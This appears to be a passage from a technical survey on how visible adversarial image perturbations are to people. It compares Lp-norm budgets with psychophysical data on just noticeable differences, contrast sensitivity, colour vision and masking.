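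Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*. Observers saw an ImageNet photograph with a shifted, rotated or enlarged version of it, and had to pick the altered one. They reached 75% correct at a shift of 0.23 degrees of the visual field, a rotation of 3.6 degrees or an enlargement of 3%. On the screen described above, seen from 57 centimetres, 0.23 degrees is about nine pixels.

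They then calculated the thresholds that people would have if pixel error determined what they noticed. They measured how large the root-mean-square error had to be before observers could detect ordinary distortions such as noise and compression, then shifted, rotated or enlarged the photographs until the error reached that level. For ImageNet pictures, this happened at a shift of 0.036 degrees, a rotation of 0.19 degrees or an enlargement of 0.8%. The observers' actual thresholds were about 6, 19 and 4 times as large. Many shifts and rotations that people miss therefore have a larger pixel error than noise they can see.

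The result for shifts depends heavily on the task. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues cite a classic threshold of 0.024 degrees for simple artificial patterns, about a tenth of their own figure. That is roughly one pixel on the example screen, slightly less than the threshold predicted from pixel error. Someone who switches back and forth between a photograph and a shifted copy in the same place may well see the image jump. The rotation result is more robust, because the classic threshold of 3 degrees is close to the new one.

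### When ten kinds of change become noticeable

The shuffling proof shows that the assumption fails, but not by how much. Sen and colleagues estimated this by measuring just noticeable differences in many directions from the same image. They used three photographs familiar from attack papers, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values.

The experiment used ten directions of change for each photograph. Eight moved a set of values towards mid-grey, so that values below 128 rose and the others fell. The sets contained 1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203 values, arranged as a central box, as scattered dots or over the animal's eyes. Some of these eight directions changed only the red channel and others changed all three. The remaining two directions came from attacks on the Inception v3 classifier, one using the one-step gradient-sign method and the other using projected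 gradient descent.

Participants used the arrow keys to find each just-noticeable difference. In the eight mid-grey directions, each press moved the chosen values by one level, up to a maximum of 128, and anyone who still saw no change could give up. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which a clean photograph suddenly became very noisy at the twentieth press. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 42 who stopped within two presses of the twentieth in all four checks.

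The table gives the median results they report for particular directions. The L2 norms are on the 0 to 255 scale. Sen and colleagues report the norms for the macaw, and the rest follow from the a√s rule.

| Photograph | Change | Values changed | Levels per value when noticed | L2 norm when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | One-step attack | nearly all | 4 | about 2,070 |
| Panda | Large central box | 30,603 | 6 | 1,050 |
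| Panda | Whole picture towards mid-grey | 268,203 | 9.5 | 4,920 |
| Panda | Scattered dots, all channels | 288 | 31 | 526 |
| Panda | Scattered dots, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 976 |
| Macaw | Projected gradient descent | nearly all | about 2 (root mean square) | 1,049 |
| Macaw | Whole picture towards mid-grey | 268,203 | 8.5 | 4,402 |
| Cat | Large central box | 30,603 | 12 | 2,099 |
| Cat | Small central box, all channels | 288 | 35 | 594 |
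| Cat | Over the eyes, red only | 288 | 37 | 628 |
| Cat | Scattered dots, red only | 288 | 62 | 1,052 |

Both kinds of error appear at the usual budget of 8/255. On the panda, the typical participant noticed the one-step attack at four levels, so the budget allows visible attacks of this kind between four and eight levels. On the cat, the typical participant did not notice the small box until 35 levels, but Inception v3 began classifying the cat as a lynx at 20. A box of 20 to 34 levels therefore fools the classifier without the typical participant noticing, but training a defence for 8/255 would never include such a box.

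The macaw results show the same problem with L2. Dividing each L2 norm by √268,203, or about 518, gives the root-mean-square change per value. Participants noticed the attack at about 2 levels, but the shift towards mid-grey only at 8.5. An L2 limit just high enough to allow every unnoticed shift towards grey would also allow attacks about four times as strong as the weakest ones participants noticed.

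These comparisons test one norm at a time. Sen and colleagues also compared directions that change the same number of values by the same amount and so have equal Lp-norms for every p. On the cat, participants noticed a change to 288 red values over the eyes at 37 levels, but noticed a change to the same number of values scattered across the picture only at 62. At 50 levels, the typical participant therefore sees the change over the eyes but not the scattered one, as the proof requires. On the panda, changes to 288 scattered values were noticeable at 31 levels when the values formed 96 whole pixels, but only at 57.5 when they were all red. Both differences remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

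Changing more values by the same amount never reduces an Lp-norm, so if the norms predicted visibility, participants would have noticed the panda's whole-picture change no later than the large box. Instead they noticed the box at 6 levels and the whole-picture change at 9.5. A change to the whole picture has no edge, and Sen and colleagues suspect that the panda's black-and-white fur made the edge of the box stand out.

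### The condition number

If some norm measured visibility correctly, the just noticeable changes to an image would all have the same norm, whatever their direction. Sen and colleagues measure the departure from this with a condition number, written κ (kappa):

κ = (largest norm at the JND) / (smallest norm at the JND)

The two norms are measured in different directions around the same image, and a perfect measure would have a κ of 1. A budget that excludes every noticeable change can be no larger than the smallest norm at the JND, while a budget that includes every unnoticed change must reach the largest. κ is the ratio between these two budgets.

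In some trials, participants gave up without seeing a difference even at 128 levels. This happened in about half the trials when the change affected a single red value, and in 13.2% of trials across all directions. Sen and colleagues therefore calculated κ twice. The first calculation drops these trials and takes the median of the rest. The second keeps them as thresholds too high to measure and uses the first quartile, the strength at which a quarter of participants had noticed the change.

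| Photograph and method | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, median without give-ups | 73,853 | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14 |
| Macaw, median without give-ups | 49,559 | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Cat, median without give-ups | 46,460 | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14 |
| Panda, first quartile | 84,379 | 163 | 20.3 | 17.1 |
| Macaw, first quartile | 23,752 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 21.6 |
| Cat, first quartile | 31,787 | 61.4 | 7.6 | 24.2 |

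(The paper prints 499,559 for the macaw at p = 1. This must be a misprint, because in every other row the value for p = 1 is about 518 times the value for p = 2.)

κ is very large for p = 1 because it compares a change to one value with a change to all 268,203. The L1 norm adds up the changes, so a change of one level everywhere has the same norm as a change of 268,203 levels in one place. L-infinity has the opposite problem because it doesn't depend on how many values change. Intermediate norms do better, and p = 3 has the lowest κ for the macaw and the cat, though L-infinity has a lower κ for the panda. Sen and colleagues also found that p = 3 gave the most consistent norms when they pooled all the directions for a photograph. Structural similarity and distances between a network's internal features had far larger condition numbers than p = 3 or L-infinity.

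Even the lowest ratio of largest to smallest norm in the table, 5.7, is far above 1. The true ratios are probably higher, because ten directions are a tiny sample of the possible ones, and testing more could raise the ratio but not lower it.

The individual values are less reliable. The panda's figures imply that participants who didn't give up noticed a single changed value at a median of 34.5 levels, but about half of such trials ended with nothing seen at 128. Leaving out the participants who saw nothing makes the change look much easier to see than it was. If the typical person cannot see it at 128 levels, the panda's κ for L2 falls from 143 to about 38 or less, and its κ for L-infinity rises from 14 to at least 32. L-infinity would then no longer look much better than L2 on that photograph.

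### How far the results can be trusted

Three photographs are too few to show how much thresholds vary across ImageNet, but one clear exception is enough to refute a rule that is supposed to hold for every image. The matched comparisons provide such exceptions, and they do not depend on condition numbers.

The participants used their own desktops, laptops and tablets, at distances nobody recorded. A threshold of four levels on the panda therefore does not correspond to any known contrast or fineness, and the threshold might be two levels or eight on another screen. Comparisons between directions are more reliable because each participant tried all of them, presumably on the same screen. Even so, a screen that blurs fine detail could distort these comparisons, because it would hide the grain of an attack more than a box.

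Being able to look back at the original probably lowered all the thresholds, but by different amounts. Noise can look wrong on its own, while a slight fading towards grey is hard to recognise without the original for comparison. The gap between the thresholds for noise and fading might well be wider for an inspector who sees only the altered picture.

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017), Berardino, Ballé and colleagues avoided most of these problems by testing observers in a laboratory with a calibrated display. Observers saw a photograph and an altered copy for one second each and chose the more distorted one, over 120 trials for each kind of change. The threshold was the L2 length at which they chose correctly 75% of the time, so it did not depend on each person's own idea of "just noticeable".

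The changes came from mathematical models of vision. If f(x) is a model's response to an image x, and J is the matrix (∂f/∂x)ᵀ(∂f/∂x), then the model predicts a threshold along a direction u, of length 1, proportional to

√(uᵀ J⁻¹ u)

When f returns the pixels unchanged, J is the identity matrix and the model predicts the same threshold in every direction. The just noticeable images then form a sphere around the original, so they all differ from it by the same L2 norm. For other models they form an ellipsoid, whose longest and shortest axes are the least and most noticeable directions. The ratio of those axes is the model's prediction of κ for L2.

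Berardino and colleagues calculated these two directions for six photographs and measured people's thresholds along each. The thresholds differed, and the gap was widest for models that imitate the early stages of the visual system. So changes of equal L2 norm also differ in visibility under controlled viewing, where people must choose an answer and cannot give up.

### Attacks that share a budget

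The same mismatch shows up between attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, a 2026 paper on attacking vision-language models, reports a test in which ten people each saw 40 altered pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. The researchers told them that half the pictures were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from a second attack and about 30% from each of the other two. Because they had to pick half the pictures, these percentages rank the attacks but are not detection rates. The attacks shared only an L-infinity limit, so some of the difference may come from how much of the budget each one used.

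*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) compares attacks that alter colour or texture with a noise-like attack at similar L-infinity norms. Viewers chose between altered and original pictures, so a score of 0.5 means they liked both equally. For the noise-like attack, the score fell from 0.497 to 0.332 when the researchers loosened its limit so that the average L-infinity norm was about 0.35, or 88 grey levels. For large colour changes, the score fell only from 0.476 to 0.437, which was not statistically significant. These scores measure preference rather than detection, and a viewer may notice that a car has changed colour but like the picture just as much.

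Changes of equal norm can even differ in whether people still recognise the subject. Sharif and colleagues made two sets of altered CIFAR-10 pictures, all at an L2 distance of 6 from their originals, one designed to preserve the pictures' structure and the other to damage it. People named 89% of the first set correctly and 57% of the second. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the budget of 0.5 now usual for CIFAR-10, so the experiment provides little evidence about changes at that budget.

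Researchers still seldom choose p with perception in mind. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, note that attack papers usually use p = 1, 2 or infinity without investigating the choice. They tested values from 1 to 2 and found that 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly. Both properties may help to hide a perturbation, but Duhme and colleagues scored them with formulas and set each budget by how far it reduced a model's accuracy. Their preferred values of p are therefore not estimates of what people can see.

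## How spatial frequency and colour affect visibility

Stripes and noise of equal norm can differ greatly in visibility, mainly because people see some spatial frequencies much better than others. Vision scientists describe this with the contrast sensitivity function, which gives an observer's sensitivity at each frequency. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold contrast, so someone who needs 0.5% contrast to detect a pattern has a sensitivity of 200 to it.

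### Measuring the curve

Otto Schade published the first such curve for human vision in 1956. Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, built on Schade's method. Their screen showed gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark bars. The grating appeared for a second and vanished for a second, while the average luminance stayed the same so that the observer could not detect the grating from a change in overall brightness. Five or ten times for each frequency, the observer adjusted the contrast until the bars were barely detectable. Campbell and Robson were the only observers, and in most experiments they looked with one eye through a small artificial pupil.

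Sensitivity peaked at 4 cycles per degree and fell on both sides. Later research found the same average peak, though *Beauty and the beholder* notes that individual peaks range from 2 to 6. Sensitivity to fine detail falls largely because of blur in the eye, while sensitivity to coarse patterns falls because of lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring nerve cells damp each other's responses, so gradual changes in luminance produce only a weak signal.

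The bars in these first measurements had soft edges because their luminance followed a sine wave. To test whether the curve also predicts thresholds for other patterns, Campbell and Robson used bars with sharp edges. This pattern, called a square wave, is the sum of a sine wave at the frequency of the bars, called the fundamental, and weaker sine waves at odd multiples of that frequency (three, five, seven and so on). The fundamental has 4/π, or about 1.27, times the contrast of the square wave. If observers detect only the fundamental, they should be about 1.27 times as sensitive to sharp bars as to soft ones. At 1 cycle per degree and above, one observer's measured ratio was 1.28.

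The observers also could not tell sharp bars from soft ones until the component at three times the bars' frequency reached its own threshold. For bars of 8 cycles per degree, this took about 40 times the contrast needed to see the bars. People therefore detect a faint pattern through its separate frequency components, so we can learn something about adversarial noise from a curve measured with gratings.

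### Luminance, size and position

*castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) fits a single formula to data from 18 studies of contrast sensitivity. Its typical error is a factor of about 1.5, roughly the expected difference between observers. Besides frequency, the formula covers several conditions that matter for altered images.

Sensitivity rises with the square root of luminance in dim light and levels off in bright light, and it levels off at a higher luminance for fine patterns than for coarse ones. When Campbell and Robson made their screen 10,000 times dimmer, sensitivity dropped and the whole curve of sensitivity against spatial frequency moved towards coarser patterns.

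Larger patterns are easier to see, up to a critical area that shrinks as the pattern gets finer. Campbell and Robson found that widening the window from 2 to 10 degrees substantially raised their sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree. They also noticed that thresholds rise when fewer than four cycles are visible. A CIFAR-10 picture shown at its actual size on the example screen is 0.8 degrees wide from 57 centimetres away. It fits only two cycles of a pattern at 2.5 cycles per degree, so people will see that pattern less well than on a large photograph.

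Sensitivity also falls with eccentricity, the distance from the point a person is looking at, and it falls faster for fine light-dark patterns than for coarse ones. Someone who glances at the middle of a picture may miss fine noise in a corner but see it when they look there directly.

### Gratings of eight grey levels against threshold

To compare a budget with these thresholds, we need a curve with numbers on it. Peter Barten's 1999 equation is a common choice, and the DICOM standard for medical displays uses a version of it. For a pattern of u cycles per degree, the sensitivity is

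S(u) = (M(u) / k) / √[ (2/T) · (1/X₀² + 1/X² + u²/N²) · (1/(ηpE) + Φ₀/(1 − e^(−(u/u₀)²))) ]

M(u) is the share of contrast that remains after blur in the eye. The first bracket after 2/T describes how much of the pattern an observer can use. X₀ is the pattern's width in degrees, while X and N limit the usable width to about 12 degrees and the usable number of cycles to about 15. The last bracket describes noise, part of which comes from the random arrival of light and matters less as the light reaching the retina, E, increases. The rest is neural noise, which DICOM's *A.2 Details of the Barten Model* treats as the limit on sensitivity at high frequencies. Lateral inhibition enters through u₀ and lowers sensitivity at low frequencies.

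The table uses the default constants in Colour, an open-source colour science library, and sets the threshold at 50% detection. It assumes a white of 200 candelas per square metre, which puts mid-grey at about 44, and gratings 5.6 degrees wide, the width of a 224-pixel image on the example screen at 57 centimetres. The last two columns give the contrast of eight levels (14%) and of one level (1.7%), each divided by the threshold.

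| Cycles per degree | Width of one bar at 57 cm | Threshold contrast | Threshold in grey levels | 8 levels, as a multiple of threshold | 1 level, as a multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 pixels | 0.66% | 0.4 | 21 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 20 pixels | 0.35% | 0.2 | 39 | 4.9 |
| 2.5 | 8 pixels | 0.20% | 0.12 | 68 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 4 pixels | 0.22% | 0.13 | 64 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 2 pixels | 0.38% | 0.22 | 36 | 4.5 |
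| 20 | 1 pixel | 1.2% | 0.7 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 30 | too fine for this screen | 4.4% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 40 | too fine for this screen | 20% | 11 | 0.7 | 0.09 |

On a plain grey background, a grating at the full 8/255 budget is far above threshold at every frequency the screen can show from this distance. It drops below threshold only between 30 and 40 cycles per degree, and the viewer would have to move back to reach those frequencies. The L-infinity norm is the same in every row, but the multiple of threshold varies by a factor of nearly 100.

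The absolute numbers are less certain than the shape of the curve. Ashraf and colleagues had to rescale most of their datasets before combining them, because measured sensitivity depends on the procedure and the exact pattern. But even an observer three times less sensitive than the table assumes would see eight levels at 20 cycles per degree and one level at 2.5. The table's assumption of a plain background is a bigger limitation, because the content of a photograph can raise these thresholds a great deal.

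Carlini and Wagner's statement that nobody can see changes to the lowest-order bit is plausible for fine noise in a detailed photograph but, given the thresholds in the table, not for every change to that bit. On a flat area where every pixel has the value 128, changing the bit can only raise a pixel to 129. A pattern of bars made this way varies by half a level above and below its mean, a contrast of about 0.9%. Bars one pixel wide would fall below the threshold, but bars two to 40 pixels wide would exceed it.

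### Banding in smooth skies

Many people have seen changes this small in ordinary images, without any attack. An 8-bit file rounds each value to the nearest level, so a smooth gradient such as a clear sky can turn into flat bands one level apart. *CAMBI*, a paper on measuring this banding in video, lists sky, ocean, sunrises and dark scenes as typical places to find it. Video compression makes the bands worse, so the steps in a film may be larger than one level.

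*A visual model for predicting chromatic banding artifacts* (Denes, Ash and colleagues, 2019) analyses banding as a perturbation. Subtracting the smooth gradient from the rounded one leaves a saw-tooth wave, which is a sum of sine waves at whole-number multiples of the band frequency. The component at k times that frequency has amplitude h/(πk), where h is the step height.

When rounding produces one-level steps around mid-grey, the strongest frequency component of the rounding error has an amplitude of about a third of a level, or 0.55% contrast. If each band is 16 pixels wide, that component lies at 2.5 cycles per degree, and its contrast is 2.7 times the threshold in the table. Rounding changes each value by at most half a level, so a perturbation can be visible at one sixteenth of the 8/255 budget.

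### Pooling over frequency and area

If the bands are 80 pixels wide instead, the strongest component lies at 0.5 cycles per degree and reaches only 0.83 of its threshold, and all the others fall further below theirs. People may still see the bands, because they have several chances to detect something.

Write cₖ for the contrast of component k divided by its threshold. A common model gives the probability of detecting that component alone as 1 − 0.5^(cₖ^β), where β sets how steeply detection improves with contrast. If the components are detected independently, the chance of missing all of them is the product of the separate chances of missing each one. The probability of seeing the bands is then

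P = 1 − 0.5^(R^β), where R = (c₁^β + c₂^β + …)^(1/β)

R is an Lp-norm with p = β, and it reaches 1 when the observer detects the pattern half the time. Psychometric functions for contrast typically have a β of about 3 to 4, which is one reason models of vision often pool with an exponent in that range. With a β of 3.5 and the sensitivities from Barten's equation, people would detect the wide bands' strongest component about 31% of the time if it were shown alone, and the whole pattern about 70% of the time.

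Denes and colleagues tested a model of this kind on nine people, who wore a virtual-reality headset and tried to pick the one rounded gradient out of four. After they adjusted the sensitivity curve to this experiment, the model's predictions fell within the error bars of the measurements. They found that an exponent β of 2 gave more consistent results than the usual 3.5, so the best value is not universal.

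The same rule describes pooling over area. A pattern covering 16 times the area gives an observer 16 times as many places to detect it. With an exponent of 4, this should halve the threshold, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. With an exponent of 2, the threshold should fall to a quarter, and with L-infinity it should not change. Baldwin and Meese raised the contrast of their patterns wherever each participant's vision was weaker, so that every part was equally easy to see. They found that sensitivity improved with the fourth root of area in both the centre of vision and the periphery.

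They attribute this result to the way the visual system combines signals rather than to independent chances of detection. In their explanation, it squares the filtered signals and adds them up, along with the noise, over the area where the observer expects the pattern. An exponent near 4 therefore summarises thresholds well but does not show what the brain does. In *A standard model for foveal detection of spatial contrast*, Watson and Ahumada (2005) fitted models to thresholds for 43 patterns, measured in 16 observers. The models combined a contrast sensitivity function with this sort of pooling.

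A norm makes sense in these models because they apply it after filtering. The model splits the perturbation into frequencies, divides each by its threshold, and then combines the results. Shuffling the pixels changes the frequencies and therefore the combined result, so the shuffling proof no longer applies. Sen and colleagues found that p = 3 was the most consistent norm on raw pixels. This may partly reflect how people pool signals, but no choice of p can replace the missing filter.

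Taking the largest filtered value, as L-infinity would, does not work well either. When Campbell and Robson tested that rule on their sharp-edged bars, using the sensitivity curve as a single filter, it overestimated the effect of the finer components. They proposed instead that the visual system has many channels, each tuned to a narrow range of frequencies. Later models have kept this idea.

### The frequency content of attacks

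Random noise of plus or minus eight levels on a flat grey image spreads its energy over every frequency the screen can show. On the example screen, more than 80% of that energy lies above 10 cycles per degree, because many more combinations of horizontal and vertical frequency produce fine patterns than coarse ones.

When each frequency is weighted by the sensitivity from Barten's equation, the noise has roughly two fifths of the root-mean-square contrast of stripes eight pixels wide, and stripes one pixel wide have roughly a sixth. The noise should still be visible on a flat background from 57 centimetres, because its coarser part alone is well above threshold.

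The one-step gradient-sign attack produces something close to this noise when the gradient changes sign irregularly from pixel to pixel. *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) describes the result in smooth parts of CIFAR-10 pictures as "rainbow snow". Real attacks are less random because gradients at neighbouring pixels are related and attackers can restrict a perturbation to chosen frequencies.

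*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* tested leading defences from the 2017 NIPS contest by restricting perturbations to low frequencies. Models trained to resist attacks were roughly as vulnerable to these perturbations as undefended models, so their apparent robustness had depended on attacks being fine-grained. The low-frequency changes were also visible at the contest's limit of 16/255. The same L-infinity budget therefore allowed both faint, fine changes that the defences could handle and more obvious low-frequency changes that they could not.

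Models do not necessarily share people's difficulty seeing fine detail, because they receive the same pixel values at any viewing distance. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed noise patterns of different frequencies to eight small open models that accept images and text, and asked whether each image contained a pattern. Most of the models were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. No model's curve of sensitivity against frequency matched the human curve in both shape and height. The models' curves also predicted how well they performed on adversarial images.

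These measurements are fairly rough. The answers changed with the wording of the question, and the fitted curve has no term for false alarms, so a model that often answered "yes" to blank images would seem more sensitive than it was.

### Red, green and blue are not equally visible

A uniform L-infinity budget allows the same change in each colour channel, but the channels contribute very unequally to luminance. On the example screen, bars one pixel wide are 11 times above threshold when all three channels vary by plus and minus eight levels. When only blue varies by that amount, the bars have a luminance contrast of about 1%, slightly below threshold.

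The blue bars also alternate in colour, but people see fine colour patterns poorly. Early vision combines the signals from the eye's three kinds of cone into a light-dark signal and two colour signals, red-green and yellow-violet. Unlike sensitivity to light-dark patterns, sensitivity to pure colour patterns does not fall at low frequencies, because the colour signals show little or no lateral inhibition, but it falls sooner at high frequencies. Ashraf and colleagues cite Kathy Mullen's 1985 finding that people can see isolated red-green patterns only up to about 12 cycles per degree. People can see light-dark patterns of more than 30 cycles per degree.

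If red rises where green falls, in the right proportion, luminance stays constant. One-pixel-wide bars made this way would be too fine for red-green vision at 57 centimetres, even if they used the whole budget. Bars eight pixels wide would lie at 2.5 cycles per degree, where people see colour well. Colour changes are therefore not always harder to notice than brightness changes.

The castleCSF model combines the three signals in much the same way as other models combine frequencies. It multiplies the contrast in each signal by the sensitivity to it, squares the results and adds them. The observer detects the pattern when the total reaches 1. No squared term can be negative, so colour contrast cannot cancel light-dark contrast.

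Colour-distance attacks exploit colour changes that are hard to see. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) replaced the usual norm with a formula for how different two colours look. Their perturbations changed red, green and blue values more than those of the Carlini and Wagner attack they adapted, but they reported that the changes were less noticeable. Such formulas compare uniform patches of colour, so they account for the eye's unequal sensitivity to the colour channels but not for its reduced sensitivity to fine detail.

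Ho and Wookey got the opposite result with a simpler method. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and judged the results themselves. To keep brightness roughly constant, they allowed changes only where some colour channels moved in opposite directions. The resulting coloured noise looked worse than the noise from the ordinary attack. Moving all three channels in the same direction sometimes looked better, because the altered pixels stayed closer to the original colours.

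Their test does not contradict the measurements of colour vision. As they acknowledge, opposite signs alone do not keep luminance constant, because green contributes much more to it than blue. People inspecting a 32-pixel picture are also likely to enlarge it. At ten times its size on the example screen, the finest pattern it can contain has 2 cycles per degree, which is coarse enough for people to see the colours clearly.

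## How brightness and texture hide a change

The grating thresholds given so far assume a plain mid-grey background, which few photographs have. In a real picture, the threshold at each point also depends on the local brightness, an effect called luminance masking, and on the surrounding pattern, an effect called contrast masking. Noise that is obvious against a clear sky may disappear in gravel. Researchers often use the term texture masking when the surrounding pattern is irregular and mixes many frequencies, as in gravel and grass.

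### Weber's law and dark areas

According to Weber's law, the smallest luminance change a person notices is a fixed fraction of the background luminance, ΔL = kL, so it doubles when the background luminance doubles. Tan and Gan (2015), in *Computational Models for Just-Noticeable Differences*, give a widely used fit in which k is about 1.1% for the most visible patterns on backgrounds brighter than about 13 candelas per square metre.

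A change of d grey levels around a value v changes the luminance by a fraction of about 2.2 × d / v. This fraction reaches Weber's threshold, k, when d = kv/2.2. The threshold in grey levels is proportional to v, so a white area should hide a change twice as large as a mid-grey area does.

Weber's law fails at low luminance. In Tan and Gan's fit, the threshold below 13 candelas per square metre is proportional to luminance to the power 0.65, so making the background ten times darker cuts the threshold to about 22% of its former value, compared with the 10% that Weber's law predicts. At 1 candela per square metre, the smallest change people can detect is 2.6%. On a screen whose white is 200 candelas per square metre, grey level 23 has a luminance of 1 candela per square metre, and Weber's law fails below about level 75.

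This loss of sensitivity is too small to hide a change of several levels in shadow, because each level also changes the luminance by a larger proportion there. Around level 23, a one-level change alters the luminance by almost 10%, so the fitted threshold is about 0.3 levels, compared with 0.6 at mid-grey.

Dark areas hide more than this in practice, partly because room light reflects off the screen and reduces the contrast. Pixels close to black also emit hardly any light, with a pixel at level 8 emitting about 0.05% as much as a white one. In *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation*, Wu, Shi and Lin (2019) illustrate this with a patch on a black background. Viewers cannot see the patch at level 5 and can hardly see it at level 15, but most see it easily at level 30.

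### The brightness formula used in image coding

Engineers who compress images want to know how much error each pixel can hide. Chou and Li (1995), in *A perceptually tuned subband image coder*, built a compression method around a map of such thresholds. For a pixel whose surroundings have an average grey level B, the brightness part of their map gives a threshold T of

T = 17 × (1 − √(B/127)) + 3 for B up to 127

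T = (3/128) × (B − 127) + 3 for B above 127

Researchers studying adversarial examples later borrowed the formula. *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses it in an attack designed to be hard to see, but replaces the average level with the brightest value among the pixel and its eight neighbours. Wu, Shi and Lin print the first line without the "+ 3". This must be a slip, since the threshold would then drop to zero just below mid-grey and jump back to 3.

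| Background level | Modelled threshold (levels) | 8 levels, as a multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 20 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 14 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 10.5 | 0.8 |
| 63 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 96 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| 127 (mid-grey) | 3 | 2.7 |
| 192 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 255 (white) | 6 | 1.3 |

A uniform budget of 8/255 is nearly three times the modelled threshold at mid-grey and less than half the threshold on black. It exceeds the threshold on every background lighter than level 63. A budget of 4/255 exceeds the threshold only between levels 113 and 169. A budget of 16/255 exceeds it from level 8 up to white.

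The second line of the formula is Weber's law in grey levels. It simplifies to about 3B/128, so the threshold is a constant 2.3% of the grey level, or about 5% of the luminance. That is far more than the 1.1% in Tan and Gan's fit, and the viewing conditions may explain much of the difference.

Tan and Gan report that the formula applies to a viewer six image heights away. At that distance, any picture is about 9.5 degrees tall. If it is 512 pixels high, each degree holds 54 pixels, and the finest pattern it can show has 27 cycles per degree. Barten's equation puts the mid-grey threshold at 0.7 levels for 20 cycles per degree and 2.5 levels for 30, so a threshold of 3 levels is reasonable for pixel-sized noise in such a picture. That threshold is much too high for stripes of 2.5 cycles per degree, which people can see at 0.12 levels. Wu, Shi and Lin acknowledge that models that work pixel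 by pixel cannot account for spatial frequency.

A CIFAR-10 picture is only 32 pixels wide. When it fills the same 9.5 degrees, each pixel looks 16 times as wide as in the 512-pixel picture, and people would see noise in the CIFAR-10 picture far more easily than the formula predicts.

The shadow values are even less certain. A change of eight levels around a background of 40 is below the modelled threshold, but on the example screen in a dark room it gives a contrast of 44%, many times what people need to see a grating. The formula probably describes a 1990s screen in a lit room better than a modern screen in a dark one.

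### How one pattern masks another

The classic measurements of contrast masking come from Legge and Foley's *Contrast masking in human vision* (1980). On each trial, one of three practised observers saw two exposures of 200 milliseconds. Both contained the same grating, the mask, and one also contained a second grating, the signal. The observer had to pick the exposure with the signal. A computer lowered the signal's contrast after three correct answers and raised it after a mistake, a procedure that converges on the contrast at which people are right 79% of the time.

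Legge and Foley kept the signal at 2 cycles per degree and used masks at seven frequencies from 1 to 4 cycles per degree, each at 11 contrasts from 0.05% to 51.2%. With no mask, observers needed a contrast of about 0.3% to detect the signal.

A faint mask made the signal easier to see. When the mask had the same frequency as the signal and a contrast of 0.4%, the detection threshold fell to about 0.12%, from about 0.3% with no mask. Stronger masks made the signal harder to see. From a mask contrast of 3.2% upwards, the threshold rose with roughly the 0.6 power of the mask's contrast, reaching about 4.5% at a mask contrast of 51.2%, about 15 times the unmasked value.

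Masking was strongest when the mask and the target had the same frequency. A mask of 1 cycle per degree needed about six times the contrast of a mask of 2 cycles per degree to raise the threshold by the same amount, and a mask of 4 cycles per degree needed about three times. On the large gratings, the dip at low contrast was even more selective for frequency and mostly disappeared once the frequencies differed by half an octave (a factor of 1.4).

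A threshold of 4.5% corresponds to 2.6 grey levels around mid-grey. Even a very strong mask of the same frequency would therefore not hide a coarse grating of eight levels, which has a contrast of 14%. Masking is more likely to hide fine noise, because fine noise has a higher threshold even without a mask.

### Gain control

Legge and Foley explain both the dip and the rise with one curve. In their model, a detector first filters the image for frequencies near the signal's. It then converts the filtered contrast r into a response

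F(r) = 45 × r^2.4 / (r² + 0.0075²)

and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added. The observer detects the signal when it raises the response by enough to stand out from this noise, about 1.1 units for 79% correct.

At low contrast, the denominator is nearly constant and the response grows as r^2.4, so the curve gets steeper as r increases. A faint mask moves the detector to a steeper part of the curve, where a smaller signal produces the required rise in response. With these constants, a single detector needs a signal contrast of about 0.4% on a blank screen but only 0.2% on top of a 0.4% mask.

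At high contrast, the r² term dominates the denominator and the response grows only as r^0.4. Its slope falls as r^−0.6, so the extra contrast needed for a fixed rise in response grows as r^0.6, the exponent Legge and Foley measured.

The detector in this model divides only by its own input, so a mask that the filter blocks has no effect. Legge and Foley could not test this for orientation because all their gratings were vertical. Foley's later measurements, published in 1994, varied the angle between mask and signal, and Watson and Solomon (1997), in *Model of visual contrast gain control and pattern masking*, fitted them well with a broader kind of division. Many detectors, each tuned to its own frequency and orientation, share a pool of inhibition. The response of detector i has the general form

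Rᵢ = rᵢᵖ / (b + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ^q)

where the sum runs over the detectors in the pool, wᵢⱼ is the influence of detector j on detector i, and b keeps the response finite when there is no pattern. This is called divisive gain control. A busy area activates many detectors, which enlarges the denominator for all of them and weakens the response to anything an attacker adds. Similar patterns still mask each other most, but a texture with many orientations can mask a perturbation that matches none of them exactly.

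### From gratings to photographs

Observers can learn exactly what a grating looks like, so they know what to ignore, but they can't do this with a patch of gravel. The title of Watson's *Entropy Masking* (1997) refers to the idea that an unfamiliar, unpredictable background masks more. Watson notes that research on masking by regular patterns and research on masking by noise had developed separately, with little contact.

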